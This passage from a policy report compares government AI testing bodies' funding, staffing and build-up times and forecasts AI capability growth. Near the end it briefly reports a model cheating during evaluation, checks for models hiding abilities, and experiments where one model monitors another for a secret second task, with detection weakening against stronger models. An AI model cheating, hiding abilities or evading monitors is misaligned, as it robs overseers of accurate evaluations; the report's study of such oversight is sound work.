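As of 12 October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made.

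Critics of the staff's informal reporting to the White House fear that it will politicise the centre's findings, while others expect it to bring prominence and perhaps money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by ABC News, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy.

The argument for placing testers close to the president has some merit. Testers in the meeting might have questioned the evidence for June's export controls on Anthropic's models. A president's attention also tends to bring large sums, as it did for Vannevar Bush in 1940. But Bush got his money within weeks, while CAISI still had $10 million in November, after about seven months of White House involvement.

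The critics' fear is harder to check, since outsiders do not see suppressed findings. The halt in publication came before the reported move, so the move did not cause it, but the two together are worse than either alone. If the centre published everything it safely could, outsiders would notice when a test of an important model failed to appear. Without publication, they have to rely on staff willing to talk to reporters. A fixed timetable for releasing at least a summary of each test would let the centre advise the president privately and still give outsiders some protection against political editing.

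### The Institute for Progress costing

IFP estimated what the centre would need to do the work set out for it in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests for weapons risks, hacking and Chinese backdoors, but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" centre, able to do all the work in the plan, would cost up to $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter.

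IFP divided the equipped centre's work into four streams, which together cost $52 million.

| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |

The rest pays for managers and support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. IFP allows $350,000 for each employee, which is 1.8 times the top salary on the general pay scale, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts. It adds 10 percent for further overheads, then 10 percent of the resulting total for contracts and grants and 8 percent of it for computing.

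These assumptions turn any budget into a rough headcount. If S is the number of staff, the cost is

S × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18,

or about $454,000 for each person.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Yearly appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation and loan, fiscal 2026 | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
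| $27 million | Administration's request, fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 185 |

On this reckoning, the three officials due to move to the White House could be about a tenth of the centre's staff.

The salary assumption looks sound, since AISI has managed to hire under a similar pay ceiling. IFP admits that using one rate for all staff makes the estimate too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

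A more doubtful assumption is that evaluations, once built, can run "for many years before needing major updates". IFP expects the engineers who build the first set to move on to other work, such as running the tests. At $350,000 each, the $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards pays for about 70 people. Suppose all 70 spend the first year building tests. If each test lasts five years, 14 people can replace the outdated ones, leaving 56 for other work. If tests last 18 months, about 47 people have to keep building them, and if they last a year, all 70 do.

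AISI's two cyber ranges stopped separating the best models within weeks, which supports the shorter estimates of how long tests stay useful. Other kinds of test may last longer. Questions about Chinese censorship, for example, do not become useless because models have improved, and coding agents are making new tests easier to build. Even so, in an equipped centre's second or third year, the people it had counted on to run tests would probably still be busy writing them. The $84 million would then buy less than IFP expects.

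The 8 percent for computing, about $5.7 million a year for the equipped centre, also looks low. If a developer charged $50 per million tokens, an attempt that used AISI's full allowance of 100 million would cost $5,000. Ten attempts by each of 20 models on six ranges would then cost $6 million, without any testing for chemical or biological risks. Developers often give testers free use of their models, which would reduce the cost, but a centre that relied on this would depend on the companies' goodwill for its budget as well as its access. AISI can use public supercomputers in addition to its £66 million, so an American centre with $84 million would be slightly less well equipped than AISI, although their totals are similar.

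IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI evaluation the same share of its government budget as Britain does. This seems too high. AISI's £66 million is about 0.005 percent of British public spending, which is about £1.3 trillion a year. The same share of the roughly $7 trillion in American federal spending would be about $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower British total, such as departmental budgets without pensions and debt interest. Even $350 million is more than 30 times what Congress gives CAISI.

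The administration could have paid for a much larger centre without a new law, so the centre's size is partly the administration's choice. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over 70 percent of it. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that flexible money. Other NIST laboratories would lose funding and would have reason to object.

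### The EU AI Office and two smaller institutes

The European Commission's decision to create the AI Office took effect in February 2024, before the EU AI Act became law. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have 140 staff, and during 2025 it put the number at more than 125. The Commission built the office out of a directorate that already worked on AI policy and research funding, so the growth was slower than it sounds.

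Much of the office does not test or regulate models. The Commission first organised it into five units: AI safety, regulation and compliance, research and robotics, innovation policy, and uses of AI for the public good. The planned 140 staff included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants as well as technical specialists. If the units had been the same size, the safety unit would have had about 28 people. That is only an illustration, but it suggests that the office's technical strength for testing models was closer to AISI's in spring 2024 than to AISI's today.

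The office's main early product was a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Independent experts wrote it in a process the office ran, and it came out in July 2025, about ten weeks after the act's deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The office has also put out contracts for technical help with its evaluations, so it may need to employ fewer testers than AISI does.

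Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that had set up bodies like AISI by late 2026. Most of these bodies are small. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. In late 2025 Australia promised A$29.9 million for an institute, which it opened in 2026 after a visit from Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer. CAISSI's appropriation is similar in size to the Canadian institute's funding, although CAISSI deals with most of the world's leading AI developers.

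### Why the bodies grew at different speeds

| Period | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce | Founded in November | Not yet founded |
| 2024 | Over 30 technical staff in May | $10 million | 140 staff planned |
| 2025–26 | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | $10 million a year, and a $10 million loan | More than 125 staff |
| Next | £120 million more promised | $27 million requested | Enforcement under the AI Act |

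Funding explains much of the difference between AISI and CAISSI. Britain committed £100 million before the taskforce had a research team, much as Roosevelt's emergency funds let Bush begin before Congress had looked at his plans. CAISSI's appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three years, which is too little to pay for a large staff. Funding does not explain why the centre stopped publishing, because it had the same appropriation when it published regularly.

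A change of director did not do the same harm in London. AISI had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, for part of 2025 and 2026, and de Zoete had taken over by September 2026. But Ian Hogarth has chaired the body almost from the start and Leung has been its chief technology officer since May 2024, so people who knew the work were there throughout. The American centre's troubles came from how its leadership changed. The government dismissed its last recruit from Anthropic within four days, and other specialists will notice that when deciding whether to leave a well-paid job.

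The bodies' mandates also matter. AISI has stayed close to one task, finding out what dangerous things the newest models can do, and has been able to hire for it. CAISI has had to move between safety, competition with China, support for industry and standards. The EU AI Office has legal duties and real powers, including the power to issue fines, but it needs people to write guidance, consult companies and prepare for court, which explains some of its slowness.

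The bodies probably differ most in their political protection. AISI has kept its funding under three prime ministers and a change of governing party. The EU AI Office rests on a regulation that member states and the European Parliament would have to amend. CAISI has neither a statute nor support that outlasts an administration, despite supportive letters from both parties. Its small budget may also understate American capacity, because the NSA and other agencies test models in secret. Those agencies do not publish their staff numbers, so the public cannot judge how much they have grown.

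AISI's weakness may also have protected it, because companies can ignore its findings and so have had little reason to lobby against it. A British regulator with the power to stop a release would be more useful in a crisis, but it would have opponents from the start.

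## Estimating how long AI oversight would take to build

To decide when to start building a regulator that can stop an AI release, a government needs to estimate how long the work will take. The earlier cases give a range of times for most of the steps.

### The earlier cases compared

The table gives the number of months from the trigger to each milestone, rounded to whole numbers. The trigger is the German attack of 10 May 1940 for the American bodies founded that year, and the release of ChatGPT for the AI bodies. A dash means the milestone does not apply or has no reliable date.

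| Body | Founding | First usable output | Working control | Full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Munitions, 1915 | 1 | – | – | – |
| NDRC and OSRD, 1940 | 2 | 9 | – | – |
| Production controls, 1940 | 1 | 10 | 38 | – |
| Price controls (OPA), 1940 | 1 | 9 | 38 | 46 |
| Office of Censorship, 1941 | Under 1 | 1 | – | – |
| TSA, 2001 | 2 | 8 | – | 16 |
| Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 | 3 | 10 | – | – |
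| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | 3 | 10 | – | – |
| AISI | 5 | 17 | Not reached after 48 | Still growing |
| CAISSI | 11 | 24 | Not reached after 48 | Not reached |
| EU AI Office | 15 | 31 | Powers from month 44, use unclear | Nearly reached in 2025 |

Governments founded every emergency body within four months of its trigger. Most of those bodies then took five to ten months to produce something outsiders used, while the AI bodies took 12 to 17 months.

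Only the wartime production and price controls have a date by which they were working. Each took 38 months to reach that point, the last 17 with full legal powers. Two agencies in one country during one war are a weak basis for a forecast, and they supervised far more firms than an AI regulator would. But no AI body provides better evidence.

### Doubling times

Those dates do not show how fast a body grows. If spending or staff multiplies by r in a year and grows at a steady rate, it doubles every

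12 × ln 2 / ln r months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Gross and Sampat give OSRD's spending as $6.2 million in its first fiscal year and $39.6 million in its second. The ratio is 6.4, so spending doubled about every 4.5 months. In the third year it reached $142.5 million, a ratio of 3.6, and the doubling time lengthened to 6.5 months. The growth did not last. OSRD had spent about $536 million by mid-1946, which leaves an average of $116 million for each of its last three years. It had handed its atomic research to the army in 1943, and the war ended in 1945.

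AISI's technical staff grew from more than 30 to more than 100 in 22 months. Replacing 12 with 22 in the formula gives a doubling time of 12.7 months. Both staff figures are minimums, so the result is approximate. It would be 14.5 months if AISI had 35 technical staff at the start, and 11 months if it had 120 at the end.

These rates give a rough idea of how long CAISI would need to reach the size IFP recommends. CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding could support about 33 people and the larger budget IFP recommends about 185, so its staff would have to double 2.5 times. That would take 32 months at AISI's pace and about 26 at Bletchley Park's. It would take 11 to 16 months at the pace OSRD's spending grew, but OSRD was mostly paying people who already worked for its contractors. A testing body that contracts out work could therefore reach a given budget in about half the time it would need to hire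 an equivalent staff, if it had enough people to judge the contractors.

### The critical path for three goals

"AI oversight" could mean at least three things, which take different amounts of time to build. A government could enlarge an existing institute until its new staff are testing the latest models. It could found a new testing body that relies on developers to volunteer access. Or it could found a body that can stop a release on its own evidence. The first two count as built when they produce their first round of test results, and the third when it has working control over releases.

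The figures below are this report's own estimates, in months. The historical records suggest the ranges, but the middle values are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones. The estimate for the testing step is based on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which puts a single evaluation at one to two weeks or more.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis for the range |
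|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for an existing institute | 1 | 4 | 12 | Moving funds within a department; waiting for the next budget |
| Founding a new body | 1 | 5 | 15 | Wartime bodies; AISI; EU AI Office |
| Director and office for a new body | 1 | 2 | 3 | AISI's start; deadline in House bill H.R. 9363 |
| First recruits at work | 3 | 6 | 11 | Average federal hiring time, without and with a top-secret clearance |
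| Tests designed, built and timed on human experts | 4 | 7 | 10 | Estimates for a hacking test |
| First round of tests and report | 1 | 1 | 2 | METR's evaluation time, plus writing up |
| Statute with power to stop a release | 2 | 18 | 36 | Lend-lease; the CAISSI bills, still not law after 31 months |
| Rules and standards under the statute | 3 | 6 | 24 | OPA's price freeze; deadline in H.R. 9363; EU enforcement powers |
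| Orders, court challenges and corrections until firms comply | 3 | 12 | 24 | OPA's 14 months between its freeze and working control |

Enlarging an institute means securing money, hiring staff, building tests and producing a first report, one after another. The existing staff can decide what to test before the recruits arrive, which shortens test-building from 4, 7 or 10 months to 3, 5 or 7.

A new testing body has more steps to complete in sequence, because somebody has to found it and appoint a director before it can recruit. It can negotiate access to models while it hires and builds tests, which takes 13 months in the middle case. The American centre signed its first access agreements about ten months after its founding, so negotiating access adds no time unless a developer refuses.

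Building a body that can stop an AI release takes two processes that can run at the same time. One is the technical work of a new testing body, which a government can set up by order while the legislature debates. The other is legal, since a statute has to pass before rules can be written under it. Enforcement can't begin until both are done.

| Assumption | Enlarging an institute | New testing body | Body that can stop a release |
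|---|---|---|---|
| All steps low | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| All steps middle | 16 | 21 | 36 |
| All steps high | 32 | 41 | 84 |
| Only money or founding changes | 13–24 | 17–31 | 36–43 |
| Only hiring changes | 13–21 | 18–26 | 36–38 |
| Only tests change | 14–18 | 18–24 | 36 |
| Only legal powers change | Not needed | Not needed | 24–84 |

The lower rows each move one input from low to high and keep every other step at its middle value. For the two testing goals, money or founding matters most, followed by hiring. For a body that can stop a release, hiring and tests hardly matter, because in the middle case the technical chain finishes in month 21 and the legal chain in month 24. Faster hiring would only make the testers wait longer for the rules. Legal powers, the last three steps in the list, can change the total by five years.

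Already having AISI would not save Britain any time, because its legal steps would still end in month 24 and enforcement would take until month 36. The European Union is further along because it has the statute and the powers. A 12-month count from August 2026 puts working control around August 2027, but only if the AI Office uses those powers and has testers good enough to defend its decisions.

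The steps are not independent, which makes the totals in the top and bottom cases more likely than they would otherwise be. A government too divided to pass a statute in three years will probably also be slow to fund a testing body, and one frightened enough to pass it in two months will hurry the other steps. Enforcement, the last step, is the least certain. No government has yet stopped a release based on its own tests, so the 12-month estimate is based on price control, where the OPA's ceilings stayed in force during court challenges. If a court suspended the first order against an AI developer, enforcement could take a year longer.

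### How fast AI is moving

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon". It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of mostly software tasks, and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the task takes people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and models often finish such tasks several times faster than people.

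METR (2026) calculated in January that the length of tasks AI models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It published an update on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

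The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out in September 2024, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose by about 19 points a year over those 15 months.

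The next table applies these rates to the middle estimates. It assumes that each trend continues, which nobody can guarantee for three years.

| Goal | Months | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Rise in Epoch's index at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging an institute | 16 | 22-fold | 5-fold | 19 points |
| New testing body | 21 | 57-fold | 8-fold | 25 points |
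| Body that can stop a release | 36 | 1,000-fold | 35-fold | 42 points |

A rise of 42 points would be nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Fable 5.2. A thousand-fold increase in the time horizon would take models from tasks that take people a week to tasks that take them about 20 years. No tester could time people on such long tasks, so a regulator founded today would have to find another way to measure the first models it tests.

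Companies release models much faster than a government could complete any of these steps. Epoch lists 13 record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every 53 days. At that rate, about 9 more would come out while a government enlarged an institute, and about 21 before it could stop a release. Record-setting models are also only a small share of the work. Epoch lists 12 models released in July 2026. If each took one or two weeks to evaluate, a testing body would need three to six teams to finish them within the month. METR has skipped some notable releases, including GPT-5.5, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate them all.

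### How reliable the measures are

The doubling time of METR's horizon seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, an untested bias that could change the doubling time as well.

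Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Long tasks are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the November update, for which METR added much longer tasks. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, because paying people to spend weeks on each task is expensive.

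Time horizons also exaggerate what models do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts drawn from METR's chart with data on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the actual horizons at OpenAI and Google, which Faisal gives as about 16 minutes and nine minutes.

Part of that difference is unsurprising, since METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messy tasks. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both measures grew at the current rate, real work would be only about 18 months behind the tests. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will widen.

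Which measure matters for oversight depends on the harm. A hacker's program either breaks into a network or fails, much like a METR task, so the faster trend is the better guide to that danger. The slower trend is a better guide to whether AI can run a company or a long research programme.

### Forecasts from late 2026

The forecasting group AI Futures Project has one of the shortest AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

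Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a fuller model gave February 2027.

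The forecast deserves attention, but it has two weaknesses. Despite unusually good access, METR wrote that much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. And less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at under 4 percent. The forecasters take the surprise as a reason to expect faster progress, but it is also a reason to trust the model less, and they could not establish why it had been wrong.

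Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a more sceptical position on the same day, 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that changes in people and organisations, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures, and its insurers have to agree. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. METR's update supports them on this point. The weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise Kapoor, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

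Whether these estimates are fast enough depends on which view is right. In the middle case, a government that started in December 2026 would finish enlarging an institute in April 2028 and could first stop a release in December 2029. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, both dates are too late. Only the two testing goals could be met that year, in August or October, and only if every step went as fast as possible. If AI spreads only as fast as organisations can adopt it, three years may be enough for most uses, because the regulator would be learning while hospitals and banks were still adapting.

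The sceptical argument is weakest for harms that don't depend on organisations changing how they work. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, write attacks on the six most recent versions of Firefox. The model worked without human help, studying security fixes that had not yet reached users, and each attack cost about $1,000. Criminals could adopt such a tool in an afternoon. A regulator that moved only fast enough to keep up with hospitals' slow adoption of AI would be too late to deal with these attacks.

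### Using AI to do the testing

AI already does some of an evaluator's routine work. In 2025 METR had an AI system review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits the review with catching many cases of cheating and helping to show that the model was probably not hiding its abilities. METR now uses language models to flag suspicious runs, and several people check what they flag.

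METR runs about 1,000 attempts for each model, which should take about a day. In practice the evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to settle the doubtful cases. More automation would help with the first two problems.

Designing tests is harder to hand over to models. In METR's November update, staff judged new evaluations that models had proposed and found none they would use, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close enough to be graded "borderline above the bar". A year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar", so this limit may not last long. Epoch got a similar result on a wider range of work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

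In the middle estimate, developing tests takes seven months, about four of which are spent building the tasks. If coding agents halved those four months, the critical path would shorten from 16 months to 14 for enlarging an institute and from 21 to 19 for creating a new testing body. Even if AI made hiring and test-building unnecessary, setting up a body that can stop a release would still take 36 months, because its statute and rules would take as long as before.

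Depending on AI reviewers is also risky. METR (2026) reported in February on experiments in which one model watched another for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task, and detection depended on the relative strength of the two models. A testing body that uses last year's model to check this year's may therefore miss more than its staff realise, and one that uses the newest model may be relying on the system it is supposed to test.

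### Shocks and advance preparation

A shock mainly shortens the steps that depend on political agreement. Suppose that after a disaster, a government found money or founded a body within a month, and passed a statute as fast as lend-lease. With every other step at its middle value, enlarging an institute would take 13 months, creating a new testing body 17, and creating a body that can stop a release 29. In this last case the legal steps would be done by month 8, but the testers would not be ready until month 17, so the delay would come from getting experts in place rather than from passing the statute.

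A government that already had a good testing body when a shock came would need about 20 months, nine fewer than one that started from nothing. Without the shock, the testing body would save no time, because the statute would still take 18 months. The case for building testing capacity early therefore depends partly on how likely a government thinks a sudden crisis is. If the government had also passed the statute and written the rules in advance, only enforcement would remain, which takes 12 months in the middle case.

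The best recent evidence about shocks is the response to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The announcement on 7 April 2026 led to an executive order eight weeks later, and then to the export controls of June. IFP points out that the White House had to assemble a task force in a hurry, even though the government had had more than a year of warning about such models. Weeks after the model's release, the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to it. By November, the shock had not led to a larger appropriation for CAISSI.

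Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) similarly argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that "standards and evaluation protocols cannot be spun up at the eleventh hour", and warn that officials without tests may have to choose between banning a model and accepting it. They also think Mythos was an easy case, because software companies could use a private version to find and fix flaws before criminals found them. A model that helped somebody make a biological weapon would call for vaccines and stockpiles, which take far longer to produce than a software patch. Their argument for preparation is persuasive, but it is a judgement based on one episode.

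IFP lists several ways to expand CAISSI without waiting for a new law, including borrowing staff, selling evaluations to other agencies, and drawing on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. It calls staff loans and paid evaluations piecemeal, and thinks they would not be enough even for its smaller version of the centre. They would still shorten the wait for money, the step that most affects the total time estimated for that goal.

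### What could lengthen the path

When a test stops working, its makers must repeat one of the longest steps in setting up a testing body. Tests expected to last for years now become too easy within months, according to Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for AI research. If the first set expires before a new body can use it, building tests will take 14 months instead of seven, and setting up the body will take 28 months instead of 21. This is most likely when the tests are ready long before the rules are. A government that expects legislation to take a long time should therefore keep part of its team writing new tests while it waits.

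Secrecy could also slow enforcement. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on the missing evidence. That may be enough for readers who trust METR, but a developer fighting an order in court could demand that the regulator prove its case, and the developer's rivals could object to the release of their own secrets. The court would need a procedure for hearing such evidence in private, and writing one could delay the rules by months.

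Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that some of the most serious risks may come from models that companies use internally without releasing them. A law that only regulates releases would not cover these models. A law that did would require inspectors inside the companies, and it would probably face stronger opposition because developers would have to show officials their unfinished research.

Finally, a national regulator cannot recall a model that anyone can download. GLM 5.3, the model that attacked Firefox, came from a Chinese company, and an American or British order would not remove the copies already in use. The estimate includes no step for reaching agreement with the governments of other countries that build frontier models, and none of the earlier cases shows how long that would take.
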